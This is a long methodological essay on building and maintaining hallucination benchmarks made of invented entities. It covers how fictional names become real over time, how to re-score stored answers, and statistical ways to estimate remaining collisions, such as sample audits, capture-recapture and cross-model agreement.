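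Language models have created similar demand. KPBS's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) reports that the *Chicago Sun-Times* and at least one edition of *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried an AI-generated list of summer books in May 2025. Only 5 of the 15 books existed. The invented ones included *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books*, the librarian Eddie Kristan says that readers then came in asking for the invented titles. There is no good evidence that anyone has since published one of them, but it would be easy, since self-publishing takes an afternoon and the demand already exists.

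Agloe, New York, is the best-known example of an invented place that became real. In the 1920s Otto Lindberg and Ernest Alpers, who made road maps for General Drafting, added a fictional hamlet at a dirt-road junction in the Catskill Mountains and made its name from their scrambled initials. It was a trap to catch rivals who copied their map. In 1930 a company called Agloe Lodge Farms bought a fishing lodge nearby and renamed it Agloe Lodge. Agloe later appeared on a map from Rand McNally, a rival company. When General Drafting complained, Rand McNally's representatives reportedly replied that the name came from county records, which showed a business there.

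Many retellings say that the business was a general store, but longtime residents say there was only ever the lodge, so it is hard to say what became real, or when. A test item that called Agloe a hamlet might have stayed valid after the lodge opened, since a lodge isn't a hamlet, but "What is Agloe?" would not have. Neither question would be usable now, because books, newspapers and a film have told the story, and a model that knows it can answer accurately and at length about a place that never had a population. In 2014 the US Geological Survey added the name to its official database, with the label "Not Official".

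### The order of four dates

An invented entity that becomes real spoils a test item if the model could have found or learned true information about the entity. Whether it could have depends on the order of four dates: the check date, the model's training cutoff, the date the entity became real, and the test date. The check and the cutoff both come before the test, but either can come first. The table assumes that text about the entity appeared online as soon as it became real.

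| Order of the dates | Model without search | Model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Became real, then check and cutoff in either order, then test | Spoiled | Spoiled |
| Check, became real, cutoff, test | Spoiled | Spoiled |
| Cutoff, became real, check, test | Usable | Spoiled |
| Check and cutoff in either order, became real, test | Usable | Spoiled |
| Check and cutoff in either order, test, became real | Usable | Usable |

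An item is spoiled for a model without search if the entity became real before the training cutoff, and for a model with search if it became real before the test. A perfect check would have caught the entity in the first and third rows, but even a perfect check would have missed it in the second and fourth because the entity didn't exist yet.

If a model can't search, testers never need to repeat a check made after its training cutoff. For example, if its training data ended in January, they can check in June that an item doesn't exist and run the test three years later. If the model can search, only a check on the day of the test gives the same protection.

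The column for models without search uses the training-data standard. Under the world standard, the item has to be removed as soon as the entity exists.

Two of the dates are often uncertain. Companies announce medicines before regulators approve them, and newspapers report on bills before they become law, so it's safer to date an item from its first public mention. The training cutoff can also change without notice. Churilov requested a DeepSeek model under a general name that was supposed to mean version 3.2, but the model name in some replies from the same period was "deepseek-v4-flash". Testers who can't determine the version should treat the test date as the cutoff.

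### How fast a test set goes out of date

If a share $d$ of the items becomes real each year, the share that is real after $t$ years is

$$c(t) = 1 - (1-d)^t$$

At 2% a year, $c$ is $1 - 0.98^{2.5}$, or about 4.9%, after two and a half years. The table gives other values.

| Become real per year | After 1 year | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
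| 5% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 22.6% |

The 2% figure is close to Churilov's rate for package names, which are unusually easy to adopt. Coined species names probably become real far more slowly. The formula assumes that every item is equally likely to become real. If a tenth of the items each had a 20% chance of becoming real every year, and the rest had none, the set would also lose 2% in the first year. But it would lose only 6.7% over five years, because fewer risky items would remain each year. In that case, replacing the risky tenth would be better than repeatedly checking the whole set.

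This decay can make newer models look less honest. Suppose two models without search both answer 2% of questions about things that don't exist. The older one's training cutoff is before the check date, so it scores 2%. The newer one's cutoff is two and a half years after the check date, so its training data covers the 4.9% of items that have become real, and it answers half of the questions about those. Its measured rate is about 4.4%. A reader would conclude that fabrication had more than doubled, when it hadn't changed.

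Jung and Gonen published *PHANTOMBENCH* in June 2026 but checked its items against Dolma, whose text ends in 2023, so the check was at least two and a half years out of date. If 2% of the items became real each year, about 3,100 of the 62,411 would already have been real at publication. The number is probably lower, because many of the names have a word order that nobody would choose, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital".

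The gap mattered less for the models tested, because for a model without search, the gap ends at its training cutoff. OLMo-7B has no gap, since it was trained on Dolma. Gemma 3's data ends in August 2024, so about 1% of the items would be real at that rate, far below its average fabrication rate of 73.3%. The problem could matter more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose data runs to January 2025. When asked when an invented term originated, it answered as if the term existed only 2.26% of the time. If 2% of the terms had become real and it answered half of the questions about them, they would account for almost half of that score. Invented terms probably become real more slowly than this, but the score is too low to rule the problem out. The gap is larger for newer models and for models with search.

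Jung and Gonen deal with ageing by generating new items with the same program, because a fixed set might end up in future training data. This helps with models that have memorised the items, but not with names that have become real since 2023, because the program would check the new items against the same corpus. A set generated in 2028 with Dolma would already be about five years out of date.

Churilov's study had this problem in its first three versions. He counted a package as invented if it was missing from lists published with Spracklen and colleagues' study, which were older than his test. When he looked up 2,464 of the names in the live registers, 161 (6.5%) belonged to packages that had existed before the models named them. These packages made up between 3.4% and 4.1% of each model's supposed hallucinations.

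### Keeping the set current

The easiest precaution is to record a check date for each item instead of one for the whole set. This adds only one column and lets anyone compare each date with a model's training cutoff, but it doesn't remove any collisions.

Checking again before every run removes items that have become real, but the time this takes depends on the kind of entity. Churilov looked up his 2,464 names by two methods in each register, then repeated the lookups at least twelve hours later. If the methods disagreed about a name, he marked it as unknown. The lookups took 14,821 automated requests and about two and a half hours. Checking cafés and festivals requires web searches whose results somebody has to read, which could take weeks for a large set.

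Testers can avoid most of that work by running the model first and checking only the items it answered. If the model abstained on an item, that item can't have been wrongly counted as a fabrication. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have become real, and that the model answers 80% of the questions about those and 5% of the rest. It answers about 88 questions, so testers check 88 items and remove the 40 real ones. The ten real items it didn't answer stay in the set, which lowers the measured fabrication rate from 5.0% to 4.9%. When comparing models, testers should check every item that any of them answered and remove the real ones for all of them. Otherwise the model whose answers they check most closely gets the most corrections.

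An expiry date on each item reminds testers to check it again. They can set the period by dividing the share of newly real items they will accept by the share that becomes real each year. For example, a limit of 1% and a rate of 2% a year give an expiry date six months after the check. Package names would need a short period, while an invented surgeon whose name is easy to look up in a register could go years without another check. Discarding expired items without rechecking them wastes a lot of work, since at a 1% limit about 99 in 100 would still not exist.

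Versioned releases let readers see which items a score is based on. Each new version should list the withdrawn items, with the reason and the date on which each became real. The main drawback is that somebody has to maintain the set for as long as people use it. Publishing the remaining items lets others find mistakes, but it also puts the names into future training data and lets people adopt them for real things. Testers can't take the names back once they are public. After Churilov removed his list, a copy remained in somebody else's public repository. One compromise is to publish a sample and keep the rest private.

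New items solve the problem of age if testers check them against current sources. They need the full set of checks, including the one for near-homonyms. They may also be easier or harder than the old items, so testers have to run at least a few models on both sets to compare them. This becomes impossible when companies withdraw the older models.

### Re-scoring old answers

When testers withdraw items, old and new scores no longer cover the same questions. Testers can fix this without rerunning any model if they kept every reply and the judge's verdict on it.

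1. Remove the withdrawn items from every model's results, including models that abstained on them.
2. Count the remaining informative answers and divide by the number of remaining items.
3. Publish the new scores for all the models together, with the version number and the old scores beside them.

Suppose an older model gave informative answers to 60 of 1,000 questions (6.0%) and a newer one to 75 (7.5%). A new check finds that 40 of the items have become real, of which the older model had answered 3 and the newer one 30. On the remaining 960 items, the newer model has the lower rate, with 45 answers (4.7%) compared with 57 (5.9%) for the older model.

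Some of the withdrawn items were still fair questions for the older model, because the entities became real after it took the test. Churilov scored each name by whether the package existed when the model produced it, so a name invented in April still counted as invented if somebody registered it in August. This approach keeps the most data and is right for scoring a single model. For comparing models, it's better to use only the items that were not withdrawn, because otherwise each model is scored on a different set of questions.

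Re-scoring also depends on good records. When Churilov re-scored his 199,840 stored answers, the rates fell by about a fifth for every model, from 4.62–6.10% to 3.63–5.02%, and the models stayed in the same order. Most of the drop came from correcting a separate error, in which he had mistaken names used inside program code for package names. He also couldn't reproduce some of his earlier figures. He had reported 127 names that all five models invented, but the stored data gave 139 even with the old method, and 104 after correction. His new version lists each change with its cause, so readers can see how much of the difference is due to outdated lists.

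Repeatedly withdrawing items slowly changes what a test measures. The names that become real are mostly the plausible ones, so the remaining names are easier to spot as invented. Testers can add new items of the same kinds to make up for this, but there are no stored answers to them from older models. It's therefore worth publishing two scores, one on the remaining original items for comparison with older models, and one on the full current set for comparing the models that are still available. The judge should also stay the same. If its maker retires it, a new judge has to regrade all the stored answers.

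## Estimating how many real items remain, and reporting the check

To correct a measured fabrication rate, testers need to estimate what share of the remaining items match real entities. They can't count these items, because they would have removed any they knew about. They can estimate the number by searching a sample much more thoroughly than the rest, or by comparing what two people found separately.

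### Auditing a random sample

After the ordinary check, testers draw a random sample of the remaining items and spend far longer on each. For an invented festival, that might mean 20 minutes of searching in the local language, reading newspaper archives and writing to the town's tourist office.

Suppose they do this for 150 items and find no collisions. The collision share could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If a share $c$ of all the items were collisions, the chance of drawing $n$ items without a single one would be $(1-c)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper end of the plausible range:

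$$(1-c)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of $1-c$ is about $-c$ when $c$ is small. For 150 items, the upper limit is 2%. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far. The rule is accurate enough for samples of more than 30.

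When the audit does find collisions, the upper limit rises:

| Collisions found in 150 items | Best estimate of the share | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 5.1% |

The limit depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the test set. An audit of 150 items would therefore give about the same limit for the 62,411 items in *PHANTOMBENCH* as for a set of 1,000. At 20 minutes per item, the audit would take 50 hours. Jung and Gonen do not estimate in their main text how many of their items are real.

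A single random sample gives little information about small categories. About 68 of the 150 items would come from the largest list of medical terms, and probably one or none from the 300 invented natural disasters. Testers who publish a rate for each category need to audit each category separately.

A limit of 2% is also too loose for the best models, because collisions distort their low scores most. If a model answers 90% of questions about real things, testers would have to audit about 540 items and find no real ones to be confident that collisions add less than half a point to its measured rate.

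All of these limits assume that the audit finds every collision in the sample. If it finds only half, the true limit after an audit of 150 items that turns up no collisions is 4%. Testers can measure the share it finds by mixing obscure real items into the sample without telling the auditor which they are. The hidden items also stop the auditor from assuming that everything on the list is invented.

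Some errors are visible only to someone who reads the whole set. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories. A 2023 audit of 1,000 training documents from each category estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a rate of 8.97% from a review of the entire training set. The gap is about twice the sampling error of the first audit. The researchers suggest that people who review a whole category see more of the borderline documents, and that some mistakes show up only across many documents. Similarly, someone who reads all 4,455 of Jung and Gonen's invented conferences might notice that a recurring phrase belongs to a real series, which a sample of ten would not reveal.

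#### Flagging the whole set with a program

Another approach is to let a program flag suspicious items in the whole set, then correct the total for the program's mistakes. *SALUS* did this for wrong labels in database benchmarks. The researchers ran their program on every task, measured its hit rate and false alarm rate on 200 randomly chosen tasks that people had labelled, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The estimated share of tasks with wrong labels was 37% for BIRD, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%, and about 27% for Spider, with an interval from 21% to 33%.

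This works much less well for collisions, because they are rare. Suppose a program flags 6% of the items, catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the invented ones. The corrected collision share is $(6-5)/(80-5)$, or 1.3%. If the false alarm rate is actually 4%, the share is 2.6%, and if it is 6%, the share is zero. A sample of 200 invented items is too small to distinguish these rates, since it would produce about 8 false alarms at 4% and 12 at 6%. Having a person search for 150 of the items gives a more useful estimate.

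#### An upper limit is not a cautious estimate

Putting the upper limit into the correction formula makes the model look better, because a higher collision share gives a lower corrected fabrication rate. If a model scores 4%, answers 90% of questions about real things and the audit of 150 items found no collisions, using the 2% limit lowers its rate to 2.2%, while using zero leaves it at 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that haven't happened yet, warns that upper limits chosen to be conservative may have the opposite effect in later calculations.

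The paper recommends combining the data with what the researcher already knows. Without that knowledge, the estimate depends on the method used. Adding one imaginary collision and one imaginary non-collision to the sample gives 0.7%, while adding half of each gives 0.3%. Testers can usually work out an expected share of collisions from the number of names the first search rejected and its coverage of control items. If that share is about 1%, and they trust it about as much as an audit of 100 items that found one collision, the combined estimate is 1 in 250, or 0.4%. Publishing the correction for both ends of the range is still worthwhile, because other people may trust the first search less.

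### Comparing two searchers

Two people can also search the same items without seeing each other's results. Suppose Anna finds 12 collisions, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Anna found 8 of Ben's 10, so she seems to find about 80% of the collisions. If her 12 are 80% of the total, there are 15. Together they found 14, which leaves one that neither of them found.

In general, if the searchers find $a$ and $b$ collisions and share $m$, the estimated total is

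$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{m}$$

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces a version of this argument to the mathematician George Pólya, who applied it to two proofreaders checking the same text. If the text has $N$ errors and the readers catch shares $p$ and $q$ of them, then the first finds $a \approx pN$ errors and the second finds $b \approx qN$. If they work independently, both find the same $m \approx pqN$ errors. Dividing $ab$ by $m$ cancels $p$ and $q$, so the estimate of $N$ doesn't depend on knowing how good either reader is. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate wild animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks, which is why the method is called capture-recapture.

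For small numbers, a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman is more accurate:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{m+1} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{N}) = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)(a-m)(b-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

For Anna and Ben, the estimate is 14.9 collisions in total, with a standard error of about 1.2. The 95% interval is 14 to about 17, so they may have missed as many as three. The lower bound is 14 because they have already found that many.

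#### Studies missed by systematic reviews

Medical researchers have used the method to estimate how many trials their literature searches miss, because a systematic review is supposed to include every relevant one. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, looked for randomised trials published in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* from January 1984 to October 1994, searching the database Medline and separately going through the journal by hand. From the overlap, they estimated that there were 160 trials in total (95% interval 158 to 164), of which both searches had missed about two (0 to 6).

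The two searches missed trials for different reasons. The Medline search missed poorly indexed trials, often because the abstract didn't describe the study design, and the hand search missed trials through human error. Poor indexing doesn't make a trial harder to spot on the page, so the searches were plausibly close to independent. Two people who type the same name into the same search engine will tend to miss the same items, so their searches are not independent.

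Reviewers have also used the method to decide when to stop searching. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* tested it on searches of four databases for studies of decision-support tools in osteoporosis care. Testers could likewise add searches until the estimated number of undetected collisions is small enough for the scores they want to publish.

#### When both searchers miss the same things

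The estimate is too low whenever the collisions that one searcher finds are also easier for the other to find. Suppose the set has 20 collisions. Ten are easy, and each searcher has a 95% chance of finding each of them. The other ten are hard, and the chance is 30%. On average each searcher finds 12.5 and they share about 10, so the formula gives about 16. Together they have found about 15, so they would conclude that about one is left, when there are about five.

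If neither searcher can find some of the real items, the estimate can be too low by any amount. For example, if Anna and Ben both rely on the web and the set includes 15 real shops that never had a web page, the formula still gives a total of 15 collisions when there are actually 30. It would give the same total if there were 500 such shops.

Testers can't rule this out from the two lists alone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares Norwegian registers of deaths at work, notes that nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent and explains why they often aren't. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death, the doctor who examines the body probably also hears that it was work-related and reports it as such on the death certificate.

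A third searcher can partly check whether the first two work independently. Suppose Carla finds 20 collisions, and Anna and Ben each found 14 of those. If they do work independently, about 10 of Carla's 20 should be on both of their lists. If 13 are, Anna and Ben tend to find the same things, and the estimate from their two lists is too low. Statisticians can model this overlap, but the estimate depends on the model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two systematic reviews for which one method estimated 82 and 140 missing articles and another estimated 127 and 188.

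Giving the searchers methods that fail for different reasons is better than correcting for their similarity afterwards. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compares two such searches of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49, a search by meaning flagged 56, and only 30 were on both lists. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 91 (78 to 104), so the two searches together missed about 16. The paper treats this estimate as a sign of what the searches miss rather than a reliable total, because they may still share some blind spots. Likewise, for invented items, a large estimate of missed collisions is a good reason to keep searching, but a small one is reassuring only if the searches were really different.

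### When models agree about an invented item

Models' answers can reveal collisions that no searcher thought to look for. Suppose four models from different companies, with web search turned off, all give 1987 as the founding year of an invented film festival. If each answer were a random choice from 40 plausible years, all four would match about once in 64,000 times, so someone should search for a real festival founded in 1987. Vague agreement is much weaker evidence, since any model asked about a film festival might answer that the festival supports independent directors.

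Real models don't pick at random, so even specific agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. If every model placed the invented "Delta Air train crash" in Atlanta, that would be weak evidence of a real crash, because models could guess Atlanta from the location of Delta's headquarters.

Disagreement between models also doesn't show that an item is invented, because models that know nothing about an obscure real festival will probably give different answers, as they would for an invented one. However, the real items that the flag misses this way are the ones that distort the measured rate least.

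#### Evidence for consistency checks

Several methods detect false statements by checking whether answers agree. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, ask follow-up questions about the facts in a model's answer and check whether the replies stay the same within one model and across different ones. Their method was more accurate than existing ones on several datasets and needed fewer resources. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) first compares a model's repeated answers with each other. If they are neither clearly consistent nor clearly inconsistent, it compares them with a second model's answers. Combining the two comparisons detected false answers clearly better than repetition alone, even when the second model was weaker than the first.

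Asking one model the same question repeatedly can mislead because some models give the same false answer every time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that between 16% and 77% of false answers, depending on the model, stayed nearly the same when repeated. Detectors that look for disagreement did much worse on these answers. This is partly true by definition, but the difference persisted in a stricter test that didn't compare repeated answers. The same prompt often produced a stable false answer from one model and a varying one from another, which is a reason to compare several models instead of asking one model many times.

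*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reached a related conclusion with 16 models. The scores from detection methods were more closely associated with whether an answer stayed the same when the prompt changed than with whether it was correct. These studies used questions about real facts, so they don't show how often agreement about an invented name indicates a collision.

#### Agreement about things that don't exist

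Models can also agree about invented things. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts it had invented, and other models often chose the same answers as the question writer, although the questions had no true answers. Older models, even large ones such as GPT-NeoX 20B, couldn't do this, but recent small models could. Agreement is easier on multiple-choice questions than on open questions about a date or a founder, but the result shows that models can share a sense of what sounds right.

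Similar training probably accounts for some of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, especially if they have the same developer or architecture. The effect is stronger for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. So comparing models from one company adds little, and the method may become less effective as models improve.

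Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation comes from how error is measured. Each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so an outcome that surprises all the models counts as a shared error. But the paper also suggests overlapping training data as a cause, since all three companies train on much of the public web. A fictional volcanologist on a popular website, or a phantom reference that many papers copied, could lead several models to the same false details.

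Testers therefore need to know how often models agree by accident. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models choose the same wrong answer with how strongly other models tend toward that answer on the same question. For invented items, testers can ask models about 50 names absent from a complete register and count how often the models agree on a date, place or person. If the models agree on 10% of these names and 12% of the main set, agreement is almost no evidence that an item is real. If they agree on only 1% of these names, each match in the main set is worth a search.

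### Dropping items because a model believes in them

A suspicious answer should lead to a search, never directly to a deletion. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes a filter based on a model's beliefs. For each entity, the researchers asked the model seven versions of short questions such as "Is X real or imaginary?", with several system prompts, and averaged the probability it gave to "real". They excluded invented entities with an average above 50% and real entities with an average below 50%.

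All 156 candidates passed on Qwen3-14B, so the five entities that the study dropped failed only on Llama-3.3-70B. Four of those five were among the 51 made-up names. The web search had found no match for any of the four, so it is unlikely that all four were real.

Even in that study, which tests whether further training makes a model treat more invented things as real, the filter makes Llama before that training look better at telling real from invented. In a subsample of 40 of the remaining made-up names, Llama gave an average probability of 21.2% that they were real. If the average were the same for all 47 remaining names, adding back four names with probabilities between 50% and 100% would raise it to between 23.5% and 27.4%.

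In a test of fabrication, the effect would be larger. Suppose a model gives informative answers about 6 of 51 invented items, a rate of 11.8%. If a filter removes four of those six, the rate falls to 2 out of 47, or 4.3%. Even if one of the four was a collision, the correct rate would be 5 out of 50, or 10%.

The filter would also favour the model it is based on. If a second model also answers 6 of the 51 items, but only one of those is among the four that the filter removed, its rate hardly changes, at 5 out of 47, or 10.6%. The first model scores 4.3%, even though the two are equally honest. Asking several models to vote doesn't solve this, because the vote would remove items that fool most models, and these are often the most useful in the test.

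A larger example shows what searching would achieve instead. Of 1,000 items, 20 are collisions. A model answers 18 of the questions about those 20 items and 98 of the questions about the other 980.

| What testers do with the 116 answered items | Measured fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | 11.6% |
| Delete them all | 0% |
| Search for them and remove the 18 real ones | 10.0% |

The true rate is 10%. Only about one in six of the answered items is real, so a model's answer is weak evidence by itself that an item exists.

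Searchers have to apply the same standard to items a model answered as to all the others, because the answer adds details that are easy to match to something real. If a model says that an invented festival takes place in an old cinema in Bologna, there may well be a real festival in one. The item is a collision only if the real festival fits the name and description in the question. If searchers accept looser matches for answered items, they will remove fabrications and make the fabrication rate too low.

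### A worked case from 300 candidates

Suppose a team generates 300 names of film festivals, each with a city, and wants to know how often a model treats them as real. The team searches for each name in two search engines and in the local language, looks it up in festival directories, and compares it with real names in other spellings. As a control, it runs the same searches for 50 obscure real festivals and finds 40 of them, so its coverage is 80%.

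| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | | 300 |
| A real festival fits the name and city | 30 | 270 |
| The name is too close to a real festival's | 12 | 258 |
| A novel or film already describes it | 3 | 255 |
| Still unclear after opening every hit | 5 | 250 |
| A thorough audit of 100 random items finds a real festival | 2 | 248 |

If the 30 real festivals found in the first searches are 80% of those among the candidates, there were about 37 or 38 in total, and about 7 should remain. The audit found 2 real festivals in 100 candidates, which implies 5 in 250. The two estimates are close enough to be believable.

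Removing the two collisions leaves 248 items, of which 98 have passed the audit and 150 have had only the ordinary check. If the audit's 2% rate holds for those 150, about 3 of them are real, or 1.2% of the 248. Because the audit was small, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.2% to 7%, which would mean anywhere from no remaining collisions to about 10 or 11. The calculation also assumes that the audit missed nothing.

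The model then gives informative answers about 27 of the 248 items, an uncorrected fabrication rate of 10.9%. To estimate how often it answers questions about collisions, the team asks the same questions about the 50 real festivals, and the model gives informative answers about 35 of them (70%). About 2 of the 27 answers were therefore probably about real festivals, and the usual correction lowers the rate to 10.2%.

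This figure is uncertain for two reasons. The corrected rate would be 8.3% with 10.6 collisions and 10.8% with almost none. The team also asked only 248 questions, and another 248 invented festivals from the same generator would give a somewhat different result. Together, these give a range of roughly 6% to 14%. Most of that range comes from the number of questions, so for this model, writing more items would help more than auditing more of them.

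The opposite is true of a second model, which answers only 5 questions, or 2.0%. If it also answers 70% of questions about real festivals, about 2 of its 5 answers were about collisions, and its corrected rate is 1.2%. But 7 collisions would be enough to explain all 5 answers, and the audit results are consistent with 7. The range for its corrected rate is zero to nearly 5%.

The team can narrow that range in an afternoon by thoroughly searching for the five festivals that the second model described. If two of them exist, the model fabricated 3 answers to 246 questions, or 1.2%, and the team doesn't need the formula. The comparison with the first model is fair only if the team treats that model's 27 items the same way.

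### What to report

Published tests often describe their existence check in a sentence or two, which leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it. Researchers who use machine learning to screen articles for systematic reviews face a similar question when they stop before reading everything. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that they should say why they stopped and how likely it is that they missed relevant papers. For a test with invented entities, the report should include:

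- The standard for nonexistence (absence from the world or from the models' training data) and the rule for deciding that a search result matches an item.
- The exact queries, including other spellings, scripts and languages.
- The search engines or corpora, with their versions, and whether a person or a program read the results.
- The registers, with the country and date of each copy, and whether the search covered dissolved or withdrawn entries.
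- The check date of every item.
- The number of candidates and the number rejected for each reason, ideally with the rejected names.
- Any use of a model to choose or remove items, with the number removed and the results when those items stay in.
- The share of known real items that the searches found.
- The size of the audit, how the team drew the sample, how many collisions it found, and the resulting estimate of the collision share with its upper limit. If two people searched separately, the report should give the length of both lists and the overlap.
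- Each model's answer rate on real items of the same kind, and its fabrication rate before and after correction, with a range.

For the festivals, most of this fits in a short table beside the scores:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 248 | 248 |
| Estimated collision share | 1.2% (0.1% to 4.3%) | 1.2% (0.1% to 4.3%) |
| Answer rate on 50 real festivals | 70% | 70% |
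| Fabrication rate, uncorrected | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Fabrication rate, corrected | 10.2% (6% to 14%) | 1.2% (0% to 5%) |
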